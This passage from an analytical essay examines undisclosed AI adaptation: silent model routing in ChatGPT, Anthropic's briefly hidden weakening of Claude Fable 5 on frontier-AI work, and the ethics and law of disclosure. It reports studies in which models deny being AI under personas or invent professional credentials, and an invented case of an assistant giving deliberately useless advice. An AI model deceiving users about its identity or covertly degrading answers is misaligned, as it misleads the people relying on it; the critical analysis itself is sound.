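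The Decoder presents this as an expansion of what OpenAI had announced, from acute distress to anything emotional. That is a little unfair, since the September post gave distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. But few readers of that post would have expected the router to switch models when they complained about work.

There were good reasons to route some of these messages to another model. GPT-4o had a record of flattery, and many of the people who most wanted to keep it had grown attached to it. Someone in a crisis may well be better off with a model that doesn't simply agree. But these reasons don't justify hiding the switch. OpenAI could have put a small label under the reply without delaying help, although a badly worded one might make a distressed person feel that the software had reported them.

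The offer to name the model on request was a poor substitute for a label, because people ask only if they already suspect something. The router treated each message separately, so even a true answer to "Which model are you?" might not name the model that had written the previous reply. Lex also found that questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness triggered a switch. If a question about the model counted as one of these, asking it could cause the switch the user was trying to detect.

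### How OpenAI's routing changed

On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI said this faster model now handled such messages as well as its reasoning model did. The switch applied when users had selected automatic routing or a model that doesn't reason first, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI said ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

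By November, some replies carried a label showing that the model had been switched. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users complained that they had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and received replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". They said that venting about work or describing fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons had triggered the switch. Their main objection was now that OpenAI overrode their choice, and they asked it to let paying customers turn the router off. Users kept objecting even though the label disclosed part of what was happening, much as Call of Duty players kept arguing about matchmaking after Activision explained it. These users were unusually engaged, as The Decoder points out, and most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model.

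OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the main object of the dispute, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The next month it gave users a setting to control automatic switching from Instant to the slower Thinking model, according to a copy of its announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* now describes a menu where business and university customers choose both the model and how long it reasons. Instant no longer switches to a higher level of thinking automatically, except in workspaces set up for specialized medical routing. Older models may still route messages automatically "for safety or personal finance features".

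The same product name can still refer to different models, depending on what people pay. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT in October 2026. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, most paid plans would use GPT-6 Sol, while the free plan and the cheapest paid plan would use GPT-6 Luna. Earlier that year, ChatGPT had switched paying users who reached their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit to GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the menu. OpenAI disclosed both arrangements, but only in documents that few subscribers read.

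### The same dispute among programmers

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming tool. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* disclosed that classifiers would monitor the new GPT-5.3-Codex model for suspicious cyber activity. It warned that developers doing legitimate security work might be affected while the company adjusted the classifiers.

Some programmers soon suspected that they were getting an older model. A contributor to the online discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* posted a reply's technical record, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted the company as planning to notify people when its checks rerouted them. By April, users could see a notice in the product as well as the model's name in the record, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan,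 2026).

OpenAI later designed a more open procedure for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, users see a message when a request needs extra safety checks, which may take time. They can wait or retry with a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises not to "silently switch models through this control". If a user's recent requests have looked risky, the checks can temporarily apply to everything that user asks of certain models, including harmless questions. Because the message is visible, users who think the checks are a mistake can send OpenAI its exact wording and the time it appeared.

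OpenAI responds more explicitly to outside companies that build on its models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests. If their traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily cut off their access to the model and return an error code that identifies the cyber policy as the reason.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model available to the public. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead, and the user saw a notice.

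Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models, meaning the most advanced ones, differently. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described new limits on these requests, with examples including work on the systems that train such models and the design of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

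The limits were negligible for most customers, but those percentages imply that a few customers would have run into them often. If the affected organizations had each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been limited (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they had sent ten times the average, which is plausible for companies that build AI, the figure would still have been about 3%.

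After an outcry among researchers, Anthropic reversed course within a day or two, telling reporters on June 10 that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. Anthropic kept restricting the same kind of work, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction altogether.

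Anthropic also edited its *System Card* (2026). A changelog entry for June 11 records that the company updated the safeguards and their description "to reflect a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model", but omits that the earlier safeguards were invisible. Section 1.5 now explains how each product reports a fallback. In Anthropic's apps, users get a notice naming the model. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to accept an answer from another model.

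Section 7.6 records some of this history because Anthropic had studied how the limits affected the model. Early prototypes of the limits made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and caused what the company calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase signs of distress. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5 said it preferred the later safeguards to the hidden ones, though it still expressed some concerns. The failed prototypes show that weakening a model can make its work confused as well as less detailed. The section does not include a measurement of how much the launched version reduced the quality of answers.

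The original card said that under the hidden limits Fable "will not fall back to a different model", but some press accounts wrongly reported that it would. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers found Fable would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model", and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it would default to a less capable one. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to a passage that Anthropic had published, whereas Engadget's wording suggests that people detected the limits by using Fable.

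The visible version was in place only briefly before Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the suspension had a separate cause, a US export-control directive.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen invisible safeguards. Users can probe visible safeguards because each notice reveals that a request triggered one, so the provider has to make them robust, which takes time. The company wrote that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, so they can ship quickly and affect very few innocent users.

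The argument for hiding limits is sound but incomplete. If attackers can learn where a limit is, the provider has to set it well short of the dangerous material, which restricts people doing harmless work on related topics.

Fable's visible safeguards were broad. Anthropic found that 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, triggered a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In ordinary use, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.03% figure, because they concern different topics and benchmarks contain more difficult science than ordinary traffic does. But they make it plausible that a visible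 safeguard for AI development would also have caught many more people than the hidden one.

A hidden filter can be better or worse for innocent users than a visible one, depending on how much each false alarm harms them. Suppose the hidden filter flags 300 requests in every million, 150 of them from the people it is meant to stop. Suppose a visible filter must be ten times as broad and flags 3,000, including the same 150. The hidden filter then wrongly flags 150 requests, and the visible one 2,850. Hiding is worse for innocent users if each hidden false alarm does more than 19 times as much harm as a visible one (2,850/150).

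A user who sees the notice might lose five minutes reading it and checking Opus 4.8's answer, so 19 such cases would take about an hour and a half in total. An engineer who follows deliberately weakened advice on a training system could lose days and might never discover why.

In such a case, the filter's scope would have to widen far more than tenfold to reverse the result. The calculation also leaves out people the filter never affects. Fable sometimes gives a poor answer for ordinary reasons, and a researcher who knows about hidden limits can't tell whether one of them is the cause, just as FIFA players couldn't tell whether a losing streak had an ordinary cause.

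Anthropic's own choices further weaken the argument that secrecy is essential against determined attackers. It used visible safeguards for biological weapons, where secrecy would matter most if the argument were right, because one success could kill many people. According to the statement, the company treated AI development differently because it wanted to release Fable quickly and had no robust visible filter ready for that topic. It could have released the model later or used a crude visible filter at first, and it did adopt a visible filter within two days.

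The case for secrecy would be stronger if there were few attackers, the harm were catastrophic, and so few innocent users were affected that the provider could contact each one. Even then, the provider could refuse the request openly without giving the exact reason. An attacker would learn that the system had flagged something, but no innocent user would rely on a bad answer.

### What hidden limits do to other people

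The most direct harm is that users rely on work the provider has made worse. Suppose a university group asks for help with a training method and gets subtly flawed code. The group may conclude that the method itself doesn't work and publish that conclusion. Anthropic's classifiers targeted narrow, advanced tasks, and the company expected few errors, but even a few can mislead people who never used Fable.

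Hidden limits also undermine the work of independent testers, who tell customers and governments how capable a model is. Their results mean little if the model quietly underperforms on some questions. Even the visible fallbacks made testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

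Testers could at least separate these results. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of graduate-level science, the first method gave 93.18% and the second 55.56%. The first score reflects what a customer with the fallback gets, and the second reflects what Fable alone will answer. With hidden weakening, testers would have only a single, lower score, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much of the shortfall was deliberate. Testers would need statistical methods even to establish that the model had been weakened.

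People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic can learn from complaints about visible fallbacks, and it says its later model, Fable 5.1, allows some security work that Fable 5 had blocked. A hidden filter produces no such complaints, so the affected users would have had no way to contest the estimate that its false positive rate was low.

The provider's commercial interest makes this worse. Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, but that it was unsure how severe the risk was. It later told *Fortune* that it also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in chips and the software that runs on them. Both concerns are serious. But the people affected were building competing models, which Anthropic's terms already prohibited, and slowing them down would help its business even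 if it did nothing for safety.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, criticized the hidden restrictions in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible restrictions frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to them. The hidden ones looked to him more like a way to protect its lead, and he wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He later praised Anthropic's quick reversal but thought the loss of trust remained. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that if the aim was to slow the frontier, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had not imposed that restriction on itself, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals would be unlikely to do so.

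Anthropic may have been entirely sincere, but because it hid the measure, outsiders lacked the evidence to tell whether it was meant for safety or to handicap competitors. When a refusal is visible, a rival can publish it and argue that the blocked work was harmless.

### Is a passage in a system card disclosure?

Anthropic did disclose the hidden limits in one sense, because the system card stated which topics they covered, what methods they used and roughly how many customers they would affect. This was more than OpenAI told GPT-4o users before its router started, and it allowed critics to object within a day. If Anthropic had written nothing, the limits might have lasted for months. It would be bad if other companies concluded from the outcry that they should omit such disclosures.

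But the passage was, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's words, "buried in a 319-page safety document". Most customers would have looked at the launch announcement instead. The extract that Lambert quotes from it describes the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying, and promises that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". That was true of those topics, but a customer who read only this extract would naturally have assumed that users would be told about all of Fable's limits.

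A general notice like this reaches ordinary users mainly through specialists who read the system card and journalists who report what the specialists find. Word spread quickly in this case because the affected users included many of the people who read system cards for a living. If Anthropic's hidden limits had applied to questions about tenancy law or infertility, the same passage might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

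The passage also gave AI developers a general reason to be suspicious of Fable but did not indicate when the suspicion was justified. That is too little disclosure for a limit that changes the quality of advice. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

### Refusing, switching and weakening

A provider that doesn't want a model to answer a request fully has four main options.

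| Method | What the user gets | What the user knows at the time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | That the provider blocked the request, and perhaps why | Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, by default |
| Open switch | An answer from another model | Which model answered | Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps |
| Silent switch | An answer from another model | Nothing, unless they ask or check the records | GPT-4o in September 2025 |
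| Silent weakening | A worse answer from the chosen model | Nothing | Fable 5's original limits on AI development |

For most people, openly switching models is the best of these options. Opus 4.8 was a strong model, and someone who asks an innocent biology question would rather have its answer than none. Refusal is better when a substitute would spoil the result, as in a benchmark or in software that a company has tested with one particular model. Anthropic's API lets developers choose between the two, which seems right.

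A silent switch deceives users about which model is answering, but the substitute still answers at its full ability and may even suit the situation better, as OpenAI believed of its safety router. The provider and outside testers also know the substitute's general strengths and faults. With silent weakening, the provider intends the answer to be less useful while the user still believes it is the best the model can do. Fable cost twice as much as Opus, and its customers were paying for exactly the ability that the software was limiting.

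Every model has been trained to avoid some subjects, and companies don't announce each effect of training. If Anthropic had trained Fable to be poor at designing chips, fewer people would have called it sabotage. Everyone would have had the same limited model, testers could have measured the weakness, and customers could have chosen another product. Anthropic instead kept the ability and built a system to withhold it from certain requests, so it could not credibly present the result as an ordinary limitation of the model.

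Accidental weakening can be just as hard for users to identify. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster replies. It also mistakenly reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. According to its release notes, OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, 25 days later. The faulty update affected everyone who used Extended and did not target particular users, but the label on the screen did not show that the setting had been reduced.

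Open switching also works less well when nobody is watching the screen. A programming agent may work alone for hours, and if the software replaces its model halfway through, the notice may go into a log that the user never opens. The finished code would then be credited to a model that wrote only part of it. To be useful, the notice would have to appear in the agent's final report, next to the work the switch affected.

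## What users should be told

A programming agent's final report could say that another model took over halfway. The extra line would cost the provider almost nothing, and it could save the user a day of looking for the wrong fault. The moral argument for telling users about adaptation starts from cases like this:

1. People rely on a system to behave as it appears to.
2. If it has changed in a way that matters to them and they don't know, their reliance is misplaced.
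3. The provider knows about the change and can tell them cheaply.
4. Anyone who invites others to rely on them, and can cheaply keep that reliance from going wrong, should do so unless a stronger reason applies.
5. So providers should tell users about changes that matter to them, unless a stronger reason applies.

Users should be told when a deployed AI's behavior toward them changes, whether or not the change needs their consent. A bakery can start putting nuts in a cake without its customers' permission, but it should still tell them.

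### Reliance in a free service

People who use an assistant for free rely on it when they act on its answers, though a provider might reply that they have no right to because they pay nothing. Someone who follows a free station map to the wrong platform still misses the train. Free users do lack some rights, and can't complain that paying customers get a better model.

The common knowledge that apps change constantly is too general to help users, even if it keeps sensible ones from counting on an assistant to stay the same. A user who has heard only that any answer might come from a test version can only trust every answer a little less, including the good ones.

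People rely on an assistant more for some tasks than for others. The same person may ask for a limerick and, an hour later, ask whether two medicines are safe together. The duty to disclose is therefore stronger for some requests, and a provider whose classifiers already sort requests by topic can often tell which ones.

### Which changes matter

The test for the tutoring app's progress report was whether knowing about the adaptation would change what people conclude or do next. Taken literally, this test covers too much, because some users would leave if they learned of any experiment, even one on the color of a button. It seems fair to count only changes in conclusions or actions that bear on what people are using the system for. People who object to all experiments still have a legitimate interest in knowing, but a public list of experiments would inform them without interrupting everyone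 else.

Small changes can also add up to one that users should be told about. For example, ten updates might each make an assistant slightly more flattering without any of them warranting a notice on its own. The provider would have to compare the current assistant with the version from six months ago and announce the total difference.

### What counts as cheap

A notice takes little effort to write, but the time users spend reading it can add up. If a label takes two seconds to read and appears on ten replies a day, a daily user spends about two hours a year reading it, which is a lot for a change as minor as a test of two fonts.

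Some losses to the provider shouldn't count against disclosure. If users stop booking hotels through an assistant after learning that it earns commission on them, the provider loses money only because it had been profiting from their ignorance. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) makes a similar point about government policy. It argues that when disclosure weakens an influence, people have probably recognized that the influence runs against their own goals, so its weakening is good, all else being equal.

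Disclosure can distort a test, because telling people which arm they are in can change how they respond, as it did for the players who felt more immersed merely because they had read about an adaptive clock. This usually justifies the company in waiting until the test is over to explain it, though the delay is easier to defend when the test is short.

Providers can also have a stronger reason for saying nothing. Ivanković and Engelen defend painting fake potholes on the road before a dangerous curve without telling drivers, because the trick saves lives. Providers similarly defend hiding safeguards because attackers find hidden ones harder to probe. But a deliberately weakened answer can mislead someone for as long as they use it, whereas the fake pothole deceives a driver for a second or two.

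### The publicity test

Governments faced this problem before chatbot companies did. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the "nudge", a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding anything or changing prices much, such as a pre-ticked box on a pension form. Their book *Nudge* (2008) limits government nudges with what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle, which bars a government from adopting a measure that it could not, or would not, justify openly to the public. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public.

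A practice can be publicly defensible without being disclosed. Kant's test is hypothetical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, so it allows actual secrecy. For example, police can defend surprise raids in general while keeping the date of the next one secret. A disclosed practice can still be indefensible. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that subliminal messages would be no more acceptable if a government openly admitted using them.

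The test's result also depends on how one describes the practice. TikTok could easily have defended "we measure the effect of new features by comparing users with and without them", but would have struggled to defend "we leave a tenth of accounts, including teenagers', without a safeguard so that we can measure daily use". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that general principles pass more easily than specific ones and that Kant gives no rule for choosing between them. A reasonable rule is that a company's description must include whatever the affected users would be most likely to object to.

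Power also distorts the result. In one of Kant's examples, a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels because the announcement doesn't weaken him. Similarly, a company whose users have no alternative could announce almost anything and keep them, so their staying doesn't show that they accept the practice.

It also matters whether the rule permitting secrecy is itself secret. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a "Glomar response"). The public doesn't learn whether the document exists, but it knows that agencies may respond this way and can argue about the practice. By contrast, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret.

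Anthropic's original limits on Claude Fable 5 resembled a Glomar response, because the company published the policy but hid each instance. It presumably believed it could defend the policy, but found within two days that it couldn't. A company's guess about what it could defend is unreliable when it benefits from the practice. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely. This is a good practical reason to prefer actual disclosure.

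Bovens thought that announcing a type of nudge was too little, but he wanted something short of announcing every instance. He proposed that a watchful person should be able to notice the nudge. Ivanković and Engelen develop this idea and point out that people learn from experience, so a driver fooled by one painted pothole may recognize the next. Users of an AI assistant can't learn this way, however attentive they are, because they see only their own version and can't tell from it what other people got, so the provider has to give them a sign they can notice.

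### Whether disclosed nudges still work

Telling users about helpful adaptations would have a serious drawback if it ruined the adaptations, as some game designers fear. Policy researchers have tested whether disclosure ruins nudges, mostly by studying defaults, the options that take effect unless a person changes them.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), people filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating which treatments they would want near death. The form came with answers already ticked, either for or against five life-prolonging treatments such as dialysis. Among people who did not know about the defaults, 46.9% of choices favored comfort when the form favored comfort and 30.2% when it favored prolonging life, a gap of 16.7 points. Among people who had read about the defaults beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%,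 a gap of 9.5 points. Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the effect survived disclosure, but it also shrank by more than two-fifths.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students €10 each and asked how much of it they would donate to a climate fund.

| What students saw | Average donation |
|---|---|
| No suggested amount | €1.67 |
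| A default of €8 | €3.24 |
| The default, with a note that it might influence them | €2.49 |
| The default, with a note that it was meant to raise donations | €2.92 |
| The default, with both notes | €2.85 |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly, which the paper cites as evidence that nudges can be both open and effective. But each group had only 39 to 46 students. By a standard power calculation, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of missing even a complete loss of the default's effect. The averages suggest that a bare warning about influence may have halved the effect, while stating the purpose may have reduced it much less. If that pattern is real, it is a reason for notices to explain what an adaptation is for.

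Pooled results are more favorable to disclosure. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies that also had a group without any nudge, and under two of the three corrections for missing unfavorable results. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online panel. Some disclosures also amounted to a request to help the researchers, which would increase compliance.

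Many participants may not have taken in the disclosure. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in several studies only about half the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a default when it wasn't disclosed, and almost 60% did when it was. If noticing a default eliminated its effect, disclosure would have cut the share of people the default influenced from about 67% to 40%, and three-fifths of the measured effect would have remained. A modest drop in the average effect is therefore compatible with a large change among the people who understood the disclosure.

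Michaelsen still concludes that if disclosure made people strongly reject nudges, this many trials would have shown it. That seems right for low-stakes defaults, but the trials are weaker evidence about an assistant that tailors its arguments to each person over several months.

Telling users about a harmful adaptation doesn't make it acceptable. If people who know about an influence follow it as readily as people who don't, the provider loses little by disclosing it, but disclosure doesn't protect users much either. David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, told Carnegie Mellon University that nudges can avoid ethical concerns only if the default is best for the individual. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, similarly found that manipulative chatbot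 design can shape users' attachments and decisions even when users know they are talking to an AI.

### Notices people stop reading

Warnings can lose some of their effect when people see them repeatedly. Ivanković and Engelen cite research showing this for the labels on cigarette packs, and *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that it can also happen with labels in chat windows. Neither source covers notices of adaptation, but there is little reason to expect those to be an exception.

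Labeling every change could leave users less well informed. A user who is in ten tests at once would see ten labels under every answer, nine about layout and one about a weaker model having replied. If she reads one label in 20 when every change is labeled, but one in two when only important changes are, she is ten times as likely to learn about the weaker model when the company leaves out the other nine labels. Companies should label only the changes that affect what a user should do with the answer, and list the rest somewhere she can look them up.

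### Forms of notice

| Form | What the user learns | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | That a kind of adaptation may happen | Almost none | Few people read it, and it doesn't say whether they are affected |
| Label at the time | That an adaptation is affecting this answer, and ideally how | Users' attention | People stop noticing it |
| Public register of experiments | What the company is testing, on how many people and why | Staff time, and rivals learn its plans | Most users will never look at it |
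| Fixed version | That the model stays the same until the user switches | Running old models, and slower fixes for users | It can still respond to the user model |
| Opt-out | That the adaptation exists and how to refuse it | Less representative tests | It protects only people who find it |
| Answer when asked | Whatever the user thought to ask | Building reliable answers | People who suspect nothing don't ask |
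| Editable panel | What the system has inferred about them | Building it, and some unwelcome discoveries | It leaves out A/B tests and what the model has learned from other people |

A register would work mainly through journalists and researchers, much as system cards do. An entry saying that TikTok planned to leave a tenth of its US users without a safeguard might have drawn objections before the test began. If publicity would spoil a low-risk test, the company could file the entry with an outside body at the start and publish it at the end. Companies should publish entries for tests that withhold protection before those tests begin, because publishing them later would not help the people at risk.

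Fixed versions suit programmers and businesses, who need to know whether their own instructions caused a fault. In the notation used for the tutoring app, a fixed version keeps the rule *P* and the arm *a* constant, but the user model *z* can still change. Fixed versions would be a poor default for everyone else. A user who chose a fixed version of GPT-4o in late April 2025 might have kept the flattering update after OpenAI withdrew it for others.

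### Asking the assistant

Asking is the most natural way to find something out in a chat, and it doesn't interrupt anyone else. Gausen and colleagues tested it on the simplest question about identity, whether the user is talking to an AI. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 trials per model.

Under an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models said they were AI nearly every time. When the prompt gave them a simple role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. With an instruction not to admit to being AI, every model admitted it in less than 1.5% of trials. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old, and newer ones may do better.

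Professional roles can have this effect as well as playful ones. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) examined 19,200 responses from 16 models with publicly available weights. Some models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions did so much less often when a prompt gave them a professional role, such as surgeon. When asked how they had acquired their knowledge, some described medical school and years of clinical experience.

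Developers can train a model to answer "Are you an AI?" truthfully because the answer is the same for every user. Questions about adaptation are harder. Whether someone is in the treatment group of a test varies by user, and the model has no access to that information unless the provider's software includes it in the model's input. Without it, the model will give an answer that merely sounds plausible. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that one model's account of itself depended on the wording of the request. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 tries, but when it wrote a diary as itself, only one of 25 entries contained any AI-related vocabulary. Answers about the service can be just as unreliable. 404 Media reports that a Meta chatbot, asked to promise not to tell anyone a secret, replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although such chats go to the company.

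The provider's software should therefore answer these questions from its own records. A user could type a set command to see which model wrote the last reply, which memories the model used and which tests, if any, affected the reply. Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed "safe phrase" that would make an AI reveal itself, but rejected it, partly because fraudsters would know which words to train their systems to resist. That objection is weaker when an honest provider runs the service and the answer doesn't come from the model. The command would still help only users who know about it.

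### Showing users the user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to show users what a chatbot has inferred about them. The prototype, TalkTuner, placed a panel beside the chat that listed the chatbot's guesses about the user's demographic traits, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%, and updated them as the conversation went on. A user could click an arrow to pin a trait, for example setting the gender to male with full confidence. The chatbot then rewrote its answer, and an alert pointed out the change.

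The rewritten answer is the most useful part, because users normally can't see how the model would answer someone different. A woman who asks about salary negotiation can pin her gender as "male" and see whether the advice gets bolder. One comparison is weak evidence because a model's answers also vary by chance, but several rewrites that shift in the same direction would be informative.

Later work has moved from demographic guesses to richer inferences, such as those about personality and relationships that Monteiro and colleagues showed to ChatGPT users. Those participants wanted control over individual inferences, and a panel for today's assistants would need to provide it. Some inferences would upset people, which isn't a good reason to hide them while the system keeps using them, but the panel could let users choose when to look.

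A panel can show only the traits its designers thought to look for. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to pick out gullible users without any written label, and a panel listing age and gender would have shown nothing unusual. Correcting a trait also would not take someone out of an A/B test. A panel is therefore a good way to fix wrong or outdated personal inferences, but it does little about other kinds of undisclosed adaptation.

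### Four invented cases

A cooking assistant might detect that some people always ask questions from their phones at dinner time and give them shorter answers. Because the stakes are low and the change is for their benefit, a general notice and a setting for longer answers would be enough. Some people would also want a panel showing every inference behind the change, such as that they usually cook for one. Others would find the panel more intrusive than the short answers.

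A medicines assistant infers from a woman's repeated questions that long answers confuse her, so it leaves out rare side effects. This is meant to help her, but an omission could hurt her, and she may take the shorter list as complete. She needs a label at the time, such as "Shortened. Show all side effects." Whether the label should also give the reason is less clear. "You seem confused" could humiliate her, but leaving out the reason makes a wrong guess harder to correct. Putting the reason one click away seems a fair compromise, though someone who thinks people have a right to know how a machine has judged them would want it on the label itself.

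A travel assistant shows a random 5% of users its partner hotels first, to test whether this earns more commission. A user might lose only €15 a night, but the purpose is the company's profit, and most people would trust the list less if they knew. The company should therefore label those hotels as sponsored. It may object that labels will reduce bookings and spoil the test, but a labelled test would measure the version that the company could defend in public. It is more debatable whether users must also be told that they were chosen at random. An entry in a register seems sufficient, though people who object to random assignment itself will disagree.

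The last assistant flags a man as possibly looking for a former partner who moved away to escape him. Instead of refusing, it gives him vague and useless suggestions so that he might give up before trying another tool. If he is looking for her, he has no claim to honest help, and the woman's safety is as strong a reason for secrecy as any provider could have. But a daughter looking for her estranged father might send almost the same messages, and she would waste weeks on bad leads. An open refusal without an explanation would spare her that, and the man would learn only that this assistant won't help him. The company could publish the general policy without revealing what triggers it. The case for deceiving him then depends on whether wasting his time makes the woman safer than a refusal would. Someone who believes it does could reasonably accept the harm to the daughter, but the company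 would need evidence of this before misleading everyone its classifier flags.

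## What the law requires

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires an AI company to tell users when its assistant starts treating them differently. A lawyer advising the companies behind the four invented assistants would have to consider rules on manipulation, advertising, recommender systems, personal data and misleading sales, most of which legislators wrote for other products. Some of these rules are strict, but where they require notice, a paragraph in a policy is mostly enough, or the notice concerns something other than the adaptation.

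### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 legislators postponed some of them. The main reasons, according to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The law entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* reports that most duties for "high-risk" systems moved to December 2027 or later. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a shorter delay to the duty to mark AI-generated content. Legislators did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

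| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output (Article 50) | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

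The longest delay affects the tutoring app. The Act treats software as high-risk if schools use it to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. A school that uses such a system will have to tell pupils that they are subject to it. The pupil who was given easier exercises without being told could therefore expect a notice from December 2027, though the school would not have to tell her what the system did to her exercises.

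### Telling people that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people are told, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a statement in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make Article 50 stricter about timing than most rules that affect adaptation.

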